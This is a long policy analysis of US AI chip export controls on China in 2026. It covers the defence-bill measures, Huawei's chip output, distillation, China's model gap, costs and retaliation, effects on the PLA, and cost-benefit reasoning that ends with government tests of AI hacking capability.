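Along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, the Senate defence bill includes a third export-control measure, the MATCH Act. It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from foreign companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. The reasoning is that keeping Nvidia's chips from China achieves less if Chinese factories can make good substitutes.

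The machines need regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing could slow factories that already have them. Faisal reports that negotiators replaced a proposed ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, so the company and the Dutch government have strong reasons to resist.

China objected to all three measures. In July, it called them a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

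### The lobbying of 2026

Sponsors wanted their bills in the NDAA because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, while a separate chip bill could wait indefinitely for a vote. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 NDAA by 15 October. Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text. The GAIN AI Act was dropped at this stage a year earlier.

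Mills (2026) reported in September, in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, that the two companies were again lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions. On 23 September, Warren joined Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Andy Kim of New Jersey at a news conference about Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren wanted Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table.

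Some conservatives also wanted the measures removed. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, urged Congress to protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. A "clean" NDAA has no unrelated additions, which is a reasonable goal because members have little time to examine what negotiators put into an enormous bill. But chips that might go to a rival's military are more relevant to defence than many of the things Congress attaches to the NDAA.

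The Megaspeed scandal made it harder for Nvidia to win the same argument again. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill the year before, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that companies outside the United States buying its chips to rent out would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring software. The requirement would make the software more useful against rental companies such as Megaspeed, but a smuggler posing as another kind of business could still avoid it.

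### Where the package stood in early December

Tim Scott was the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed, and he gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that this was his first signal of support for the bills. Faisal writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures, and that Bloomberg reported they could release the defence package within days. Both chambers would still have to pass the package, and the president would have to sign it.

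Warren supports all three measures as well, so the Banking Committee's two leaders agree on them although they disagree about most of AI policy.

The White House's position was much less clear. On 30 November, Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected Blackwell sales to China. The next day he played down calls for tighter controls on the same chips. Trump said Huang had newer products coming that would leave Blackwell "somewhat obsolete or older", and that Huang would like to be able to sell Blackwell to China. He added, "That's a view that some people have," according to The Korea Times' *Trump says Huang statement to Congress sounded 'very truthful'* (2026).

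These statements are compatible if Trump means to refuse Blackwell sales now and allow them later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*, reads his remarks similarly. Trump allowed H200 sales only once Nvidia had a newer generation on the market, so he might well do the same with Blackwell. An 18-month ban would probably still be in force when he wanted to allow those sales.

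Scripps News' *White House downplays security risk of Jensen Huang's affair* (2026) reported that White House staff played down the chance that Nvidia's security lapses had let advanced chips reach the wrong people. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have to carry out all three measures, was due to appear before the Banking Committee on 17 December.

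On 3 December, legislators were still hoping for Trump's approval, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (Washington Sun, 2026). He could veto the defence bill over the chip measures, but he would then hold up the military's annual legislation to keep open the option of selling chips to China. He vetoed an earlier defence bill in December 2020 for other reasons, and Congress overrode him.

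## Whether denial works: Chinese chips, workarounds and lost sales

The three measures in the defence bill are based on the assumption that keeping American chips and chipmaking machines out of China leaves Chinese users with less computing power. This is largely true for Chinese AI companies, though they have found ways around much of the shortage. There is very little evidence on whether it is true for the PLA.

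### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Epoch compares the totals in H100-equivalents, dividing the combined speed of each company's chips by the speed of one H100.

| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
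| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit speed of a leading chip (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip (terabytes per second) | 4 (950DT version) | 8 |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The true figure may be lower, because Huawei's software makes poorer use of its chips than Nvidia's does. The specifications of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, give it about three-quarters of the H100's speed, but DeepSeek's researchers, whom McGuire cites, got only 60 percent in use.

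The research firm DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025, and to reach about 13 percent of the world market. That looks much better for China than Epoch's figure, partly because it includes Huawei's Chinese rivals and apparently also because it counts slow and fast chips equally.

Chinese factories have trouble making fast chips because they lack the best equipment. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, uses older machines that print a fine pattern in several passes, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects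 $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, SMIC also needs around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar technology.

Another problem is yield, the share of chips that work. If defects are scattered evenly over a wafer, larger chips are more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

In Epoch's example, a factory where 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work would find that only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips do. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 18 percent for each of the 910C's two 665-square-millimetre pieces of silicon and 35 percent for the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre pieces. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but the higher yield is probably why Huawei made the 950's silicon smaller, even though the chip has a lower TPP than the 910C.

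Huawei's biggest constraint now, however, is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. By then, Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use Chinese HBM. Half will be a version of the 950 with slower memory. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would soon have more than enough capacity to make the processors, which fits Epoch's view that memory is the bottleneck.

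Epoch expects that without foreign memory, Huawei will produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide would raise Huawei's output to 11 percent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei reaches 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents by 2030, so the controls may delay a large Chinese chip industry without preventing one.

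### How much computing power China can use

Chinese companies use foreign chips as well as Chinese ones. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up the chips from every source before any H200 deliveries.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
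| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power. A colleague's separate estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese models need, was almost the same, though both estimates are rough.

Companies in China can use many more AI chips than they own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share they own at just over 5 percent and falling at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which make up more than half of ChinaTalk's total. So the controls have greatly reduced what Chinese companies own, though smuggling and renting have roughly doubled what they can use.

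Chinese developers themselves complain about the shortage. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint. eWeek's *China’s ‘AI Tigers’ Pounce* reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, limited new sign-ups after demand for one of its models strained its capacity. In January, according to an analysis by the journalist John Liu, Alibaba's Justin Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent". The chip shortage may partly explain his low estimate, but there are other possible reasons.

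The newest evidence comes from Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, which relied partly on rented chips. In November, BIS's remote access rule threatened that supply. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that, in the same week, Moonshot dropped a $150 million plan to use Nvidia chips at a data centre in Indonesia. At the late-October price of $7.72 an hour per B300, that sum would have rented about 2,200 B300s for a year.

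Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed people familiar with the company cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). This forecast applies only to a total loss, which is a demanding condition. Moonshot was also looking for chips in Europe, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a contract for 32 servers with banned chips, probably 256 chips in all. Moonshot disputes the documents.

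Still, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal within days of the rule, apparently because of it. That is better evidence of the rule's effect than complaints alone would be.

### How far behind Chinese models are

If the controls work, Chinese models should be worse than American ones, and they are. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

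Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building websites and apps in one set of tests. Moonshot planned to make K3 open-weight, so that anyone could download and run it. Analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) saw K3 as a sign of the limits of chip controls.

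Estimates of the gap after K3 vary widely. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, arguing that China has caught up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* still puts the gap at six to eight months. State-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) claims the performance gap is about 3 percent, but models with similar test scores can still differ greatly on difficult work.

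The answer also depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American test, found K3 significantly worse than the best recent models at cyber tasks. For someone worried about the PLA, that result matters more than performance on websites.

A gap of several months is smaller than the difference in computing power would suggest. By McGuire's figure, the computing used for leading training runs grows 4.2-fold a year. If China has 14 percent of the world's computing power, everyone else has about six times as much, and leading developers would need around 15 months to increase their training runs sixfold. The comparison is crude because no company trains a model on a whole country's chips. But it suggests that Chinese developers have made up about half of their disadvantage in other ways, such as better engineering and learning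 from American companies' earlier work.

The gap has also narrowed while the controls have been in force. The UK institute estimated that open models were six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind more recently, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This trend is evidence against the claim that the controls are widening America's lead in models, but it doesn't show that they have had no effect, because the gap might have closed completely without them.

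The shortage may hurt Chinese companies more when they run their models than when they build them. A company with too few chips can build an excellent model and still struggle to serve millions of customers. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that K3 needs sophisticated chips, almost all of them American-made, and that Moonshot charges more for it than OpenAI and Anthropic charge for some versions of their flagship models.

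### Training on American models' answers

Developers need fewer chips if they use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They can ask an expensive American model a hard question once and reuse the answer in every later training run.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In a typical example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

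Distillation is legal in itself and common outside China, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. He also said Moonshot had used banned chips in Thailand, probably for training, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If both claims are true, K3 is evidence of how well Chinese developers can evade the controls, and much weaker evidence that they can do without American technology.

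Informed sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A joint report from House committees, published in November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), finds that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models.

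The best test so far comes from American companies' efforts to make distillation harder. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of improved safeguards against distillation, according to one of The Business Times' sources. That supports the official's view a little. But Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month and said it performed as well as models about three to four times its size, so it can apparently make progress in other ways too.

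Distillation weakens the case for relying on chip controls alone, because limits on Nvidia's exports don't stop a Chinese developer from asking an American model questions and collecting the answers as training data. A distilled model still takes computing power to train, and it won't be able to do everything the original can.

### The dependence argument

David Sacks and Huang both want Chinese AI to run on American chips. Chinese companies that could buy from Nvidia would have less reason to help Huawei improve.

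The argument is strongest for software. Programmers have spent years building on CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing programs for its chips. Moving to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, means rewriting code and running into more faults. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia. Without access to Nvidia's chips, DeepSeek would have had to keep trying, and Huawei would have learned what to fix. Epoch thinks this feedback could eventually make CANN competitive.

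But selling Nvidia's chips to China does little to reduce Huawei's production while memory is the bottleneck. Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make, so Huawei can sell nearly everything it produces whether or not they can also buy H200s, and any H200s would add to China's total supply. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May would have given China about as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself in a year until at least 2028.

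The dependence argument gets stronger as Huawei's memory supply improves, because Nvidia could then take sales from Huawei. By then, though, Chinese buyers may have little freedom to choose Nvidia.

Beijing has wanted its own chip industry since long before the 2022 controls, and it set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20. In September the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, made specially for China.

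McGuire thinks Beijing almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That looked like a good guess in December 2025, when Trump offered the H200. But Beijing limited purchases of the H200 as well. Even under relaxed Chinese rules, deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came to only about 2 percent of the chips BIS had approved. A government that was only bargaining would probably have taken more.

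The United States has also made dependence on its chips look risky by repeatedly cutting off ones that China had been buying. That dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut off supply again, and that possibility is a good reason for China to keep paying for Huawei's chips even when Nvidia's are better.

### What the controls cost

McGuire writes that China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Huang says Nvidia's business there has "dropped to zero". Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, some of which would probably have gone to Nvidia otherwise. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the Chinese market will be worth $67 billion a year by 2030 and that Chinese companies will supply 86 percent of it.

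Nvidia could spend some of that money on research. In the year to January 2025, it earned $17.1 billion of its $130.5 billion in revenue from China and Hong Kong and spent $12.9 billion on research, according to its accounts. If research spending fell in proportion to revenue, losing those sales would reduce it by about $1.7 billion a year. But Nvidia's revenue grew by more than 60 percent the following year and it spent more on research, so any such reduction is hard to detect.

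Nvidia can also sell most of the chips elsewhere. ABC News reports that factories and memory suppliers have struggled to keep up with demand for AI chips. While that lasts, a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China usually goes to another customer, so the lost Chinese revenue overstates Nvidia's loss. The shortage could end quickly. Nvidia has lost more than $2 trillion in market value since October 2026, and if American companies cut their spending on AI, losing Chinese sales would hurt it much more.

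Brookings objects more broadly that leaving China's market to other suppliers will encourage a global AI industry built on non-American technology. For now Huawei can hardly meet demand at home, so it has few chips to export, but the concern is more serious for the 2030s.

The harm from Chinese retaliation is harder to estimate. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced the memory restrictions, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony. Gallium is used in military radars. In October 2025, after the United States extended its blacklists to subsidiaries, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets for missiles and fighter jets. The following month, the United States suspended the blacklist extension and China suspended the rare earth controls. China's response to the three chip bills in July 2026 was much milder.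 Its embassy issued a statement that made no specific threat.

Hawks who support chip controls for military reasons should take this risk seriously, because a cut-off of such metals could hurt American weapons production more directly than Nvidia's lost sales do.

### Effects on the PLA

Almost everything researchers can measure about the controls concerns companies: how many chips they have, when they release models and how well the models do on tests. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the PLA, so researchers have to guess its losses from what happens to its suppliers.

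A chip shortage in China doesn't imply that the PLA is short of chips. Even on generous assumptions, the PLA's documented orders come to perhaps 8,100 chips over seven years, about half a percent of what Huawei will make in 2026 alone. Classified projects could need far more, but the government could presumably give the military priority over AI companies.

Running a leading model also takes few chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Sixteen of Huawei's 950DTs, with 96 gigabytes of memory each, would have just enough room for them. China's police could make do with Huawei's chips too. On the assumptions used for Pudong's cameras, even the version of the 950 with slower memory could analyse about 32 video streams with a language model, half as many as an H200 could.

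The PLA might instead suffer by getting worse models. Suppose it always downloads Moonshot's newest model. If Moonshot releases one every six months, the PLA's model is three months old on average. With yearly releases, the average age rises to six months. An army that takes years to adopt new equipment might not notice the extra three months, and it could switch to another Chinese company's model.

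Z.ai is a more direct case. The House committees' November report has an annex on the company's connection with the PLA's Cyberspace Force. Because of the new limits on computing, Z.ai may not finish GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. If the force is waiting for that model, the controls may have delayed the force by several months, though it could use GLM-5.4 in the meantime.

Faster chips could matter more in the field, where a commander may not be able to wait for an answer. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese translation of a CNAS report, relays the report's assessment that leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and response times have kept the PLA from deploying them widely. Better chips would help with both problems, but how much depends on what hardware the PLA uses now and how quickly it needs answers,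 and neither is public.

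## Whether the case holds without AGI

Nobody has measured how much chip controls hurt the PLA, so anyone who supports them for military reasons is relying on an argument. The timeline-free case has four premises:

1. The PLA, the police or weapons designers could do more harm if they had more computing power.
2. The US government cannot sell chips to Chinese civilians and reliably keep them from those users.
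3. Controls leave those users with less computing power than they would otherwise have.
4. Each year, the harm that controls prevent is worth more than they cost.

Someone who thinks AGI is impossible could accept all four.

### Testing the premises

A shortage of computing power would hinder only some harmful uses. It would hinder a police ministry that wanted a language model to watch every camera in China, or a laboratory simulating a new warhead, though BIS's thresholds barely measure the double-precision speed such a laboratory needs. It would hardly affect police who score people from a list of tags, or a unit that runs a downloaded model on one server. Hawks need to say which uses they mean, because a shortage would do little to limit several of the ones they mention.

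The claim that chips sold for civilian use cannot be kept from the Chinese military has the best support. Most of the PLA's AI suppliers in CSET's study were private companies, and a cloud company can rent chips to the military without moving them. McGuire, whom Khawam quotes, concludes that no policy on selling AI chips to China can be permissive, enforceable and protective of national security at once.

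However, weak separation between China's civilian and military sectors doesn't mean that the PLA gets whatever civilians have. In late 2025, Ben Buchanan, who worked on the 2022 rule in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he would love to know how far companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek work with the PLA, and how far they keep their distance. He had served in the White House for four years, so either the evidence is thin or he could not discuss it.

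The argument most easily goes wrong in its premise about supply. Hawks often show that Chinese AI companies are short of chips and then talk as if the army were too, though the government could supply the army first.

Nobody has put a credible figure on the benefits of the controls, but one can still work out how large they would have to be to exceed the costs.

### A simple model

Let b be the yearly benefit of the controls and c their yearly cost. Let T be the number of years until Chinese chips catch up, after which the controls achieve nothing. Finally, let K be the later loss from having sped up China's own chip industry. The controls are worth having if:

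(b − c) × T > K

Critics of the 2022 rule were already worried that Nvidia's lost sales would go to its Chinese rivals. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, summarises their reasoning.

Someone who believes AGI may be close adds another term. If p is the chance that AGI arrives within T years, and L is the value of leading when it does, the test becomes:

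(b − c) × T + p × L > K

The numbers in this table are invented, in billions of dollars, and only show how the test works.

| Example | b | c | T | (b − c) × T | p × L | K | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large military benefit | 8 | 5 | 6 years | 18 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| Small military benefit | 6 | 5 | 6 years | 6 | 0 | 12 | No |
| Small military benefit, with AGI | 6 | 5 | 6 years | 6 | 10% × 100 = 10 | 12 | Yes |

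If the military benefit is $8 billion a year, the controls are justified even without AGI, but if it is $6 billion, they are justified only if AGI is fairly likely. Researchers are far from being able to estimate the benefit that precisely.

In the example with a small benefit, someone who has no view on AGI can't tell whether to support the controls. The controls are justified if p, the chance of AGI, is above 6 percent, and this person can't set p at zero, because that would be a view. The timeline-free case helps them only if the military benefit is large enough to justify the controls by itself.

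In the AGI term, L should include only the advantage that the controls produce. If the United States would lead anyway, or China would catch up regardless, the controls add little. If they would determine who leads in only one in ten of the futures where AGI arrives in time, the term falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, and the case for the controls fails again.

The example with a large benefit is also fragile. If there is a one in ten chance each year that China retaliates by cutting off an important metal, at a cost of $20 billion, the expected yearly cost rises by $2 billion. The total over six years then drops from $18 billion to $6 billion, and the controls are no longer worth having.

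On the other hand, K matters less now than it did in 2022, when the United States was deciding whether to start the controls. Huawei can already sell nearly everything it makes, and Beijing discourages purchases of Nvidia's chips even when Washington allows them, so lifting the controls now would probably recover only a small part of K. If so, the decision to keep them depends mostly on whether b is greater than c, and even a military benefit of $6 billion would be enough.

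### If the military needs few chips

A much harder problem for the hawks is that the PLA seems to need few chips. Its documented orders total several thousand over seven years, while Congress and BIS are arguing about hundreds of thousands or millions.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China would have 5 million AI chips without controls and 1 million with them, and that the PLA wants 20,000. The controls would cut China's supply by 80 percent. The PLA would then need 2 percent of the supply instead of 0.4 percent, which the government could still easily provide. To leave the PLA short, the controls would have to cut the supply by more than 99.6 percent.

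A limit on millions of chips makes sense mainly if China's total computing power matters, and the most familiar reason to think it does is AGI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this argument openly in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote in January 2025 that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips.

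Amodei argued that if China also had these AI systems, it could direct more of its talent and industry to military uses and might take a commanding lead. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have them for a while. They might then turn that lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

The quantity objection doesn't apply to this argument, because the harm Amodei fears requires millions of chips. He doesn't think the controls were ever meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands. He wrote that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

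Amodei's standard allows for a few tens of thousands of chips to leak, which is more than the PLA is known to have ordered. The controls could therefore fully meet his standard even if the PLA bought every AI chip in those orders. Hawks cannot use his defence of leaky controls and still promise to keep American chips from the Chinese military.

### What the designers of the 2022 rule wanted

The officials behind the 2022 rule cared about China's total computing power. Before that rule, according to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), the United States had mostly blocked exports that were likely to have military uses or would erode its advantage in commercial technologies that armed forces might also use.

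Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a broader aim on 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

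Sullivan never mentioned AGI. He said that advances in computing were driving military modernisation, economic growth and discoveries in nearly every science. His speech is good evidence that someone can want the largest possible lead without expecting AGI, but he did not estimate what the lead was worth.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said his team had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and the modelling of codes and ciphers, and he thinks those reasons were true and sufficient.

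But they don't seem to be what convinced him. In the same interview, he traced his conviction to the scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. He had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that Washington should pay less attention to data and more to computing power. In an earlier conversation with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, excerpted in the forum post *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he called the controls a "robustly good thing" that officials could do early to give themselves more room before a transformative technology arrived.

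It isn't dishonest to act for one reason and offer another that more people will accept, though the published reasons still have to hold up on their own. The difference between the two may explain why BIS wrote a rule whose main thresholds measure AI performance, then defended it partly by citing nuclear weapons, which depend on a different kind of arithmetic.

### Running models at scale

Those who think the military case for chip controls holds regardless of when AGI arrives can reply that the PLA's current hardware orders don't reliably predict its future needs. An army needs many more servers to use AI everywhere than to test it.

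This is true, but the number of chips needed is still fairly small. Suppose 500,000 officers and analysts had access to a language model, a tenth of them used it at any moment, and an eight-chip server could handle 100 of them at once. The PLA would need 500 servers, or 4,000 chips. If all 500,000 instead had an AI agent working for them around the clock, at the same 100 per server, the PLA would need 40,000 chips. That is less than 3 percent of the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

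The reply works better for a whole economy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that being first to develop a technology matters less than people think. According to EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, an introduction to a podcast interview with him, what counts is how well a country spreads general-purpose technologies, those used throughout the economy, such as electricity. In an interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding describes a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades.

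If Ding is right, China's total computing power could matter a great deal without AGI, because thousands of ordinary companies need chips to run AI. A richer China could also afford a stronger military. But Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies, so it may keep its advantage without controls. Chinese chips would also have plenty of time to catch up over the several decades his theory covers.

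The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) uses Ding's book to argue against the controls, saying that the race has no finish line that gives the winner ultimate power, only gradual gains. That is a reasonable objection to Scott's talk of a race that someone will win. It weakens the military arguments much less, since gradual gains can still make an army more dangerous.

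### Raising costs, and the failure of checks on buyers

Another reply is that controls can be useful without keeping every chip from the PLA. Sullivan made this point about Russia, saying Western restrictions had forced its military to use chips from dishwashers. He thought controls could hurt an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces on the battlefield.

The controls cost the PLA very little money. If they add $40,000 to the price of each chip, and the PLA buys 8,100 chips over seven years (a generous estimate), it would pay an extra $46 million a year, or about 0.02 percent of a military budget of more than $200 billion. Delay is a better argument for the controls, because Costello thought the PLA had needed about a year to adapt to the restrictions. But the PLA can also turn to Huawei, while Russia had no comparable chipmaker.

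Hawks can also point out that BIS set broad limits because it cannot tell which Chinese buyers will help the PLA. That is a sensible reason for a national limit, but it doesn't answer the quantity objection. If the PLA can get 20,000 chips from a national supply of 1 million, the reason for the limit makes no difference.

The one exception is that the failed checks are a strong argument for people who object to American companies supplying the PLA at all, whether or not it could manage without them. Like the complicity argument about surveillance, their objection is about sellers' duties, so the size of the order hardly matters.

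### AI models that are already weapons

The most promising reply concerns hacking. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that nobody had planted a way into the network. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which block many such requests in public use.

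Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the test network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

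The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Irregular, a security company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. The PLA's best human hackers may well still be better, but they can't work on thousands of networks at once.

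At first sight, these results make the quantity objection even stronger. At the late-October price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, $168 would rent one chip for about 22 hours. A thousand B300s could therefore carry out roughly 400,000 such attacks a year. (This is only a rough guide, because OpenAI's prices don't reveal how much computing the model uses.)

But the PLA would also need a model that good, and somebody has to train it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that a slightly older model may be no substitute. Training a small model just for hacking may not work either. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute thinks these abilities increasingly come from general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, the surest way to get an excellent hacking model is to build an excellent general one, which takes a very large number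 of chips.

This answers the quantity objection. The weapon takes many chips to create but few to use, so a limit on China's total supply could delay it even if the PLA always had enough chips to run it.

### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on how fast models are improving. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. (It measures length by how long a human expert would take.) At that rate:

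ratio of task lengths = 2^(delay in months ÷ 4.7)

If Chinese models are seven months behind, American models can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months. A 12-month lead would increase the ratio to 5.9, and a 24-month lead would increase it to 34 if the trend continued that long.

A lead like this would be most useful to people defending computers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic writes that with the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Each bug they fix before China has a comparable model is one that the PLA can't use against people who install the update.

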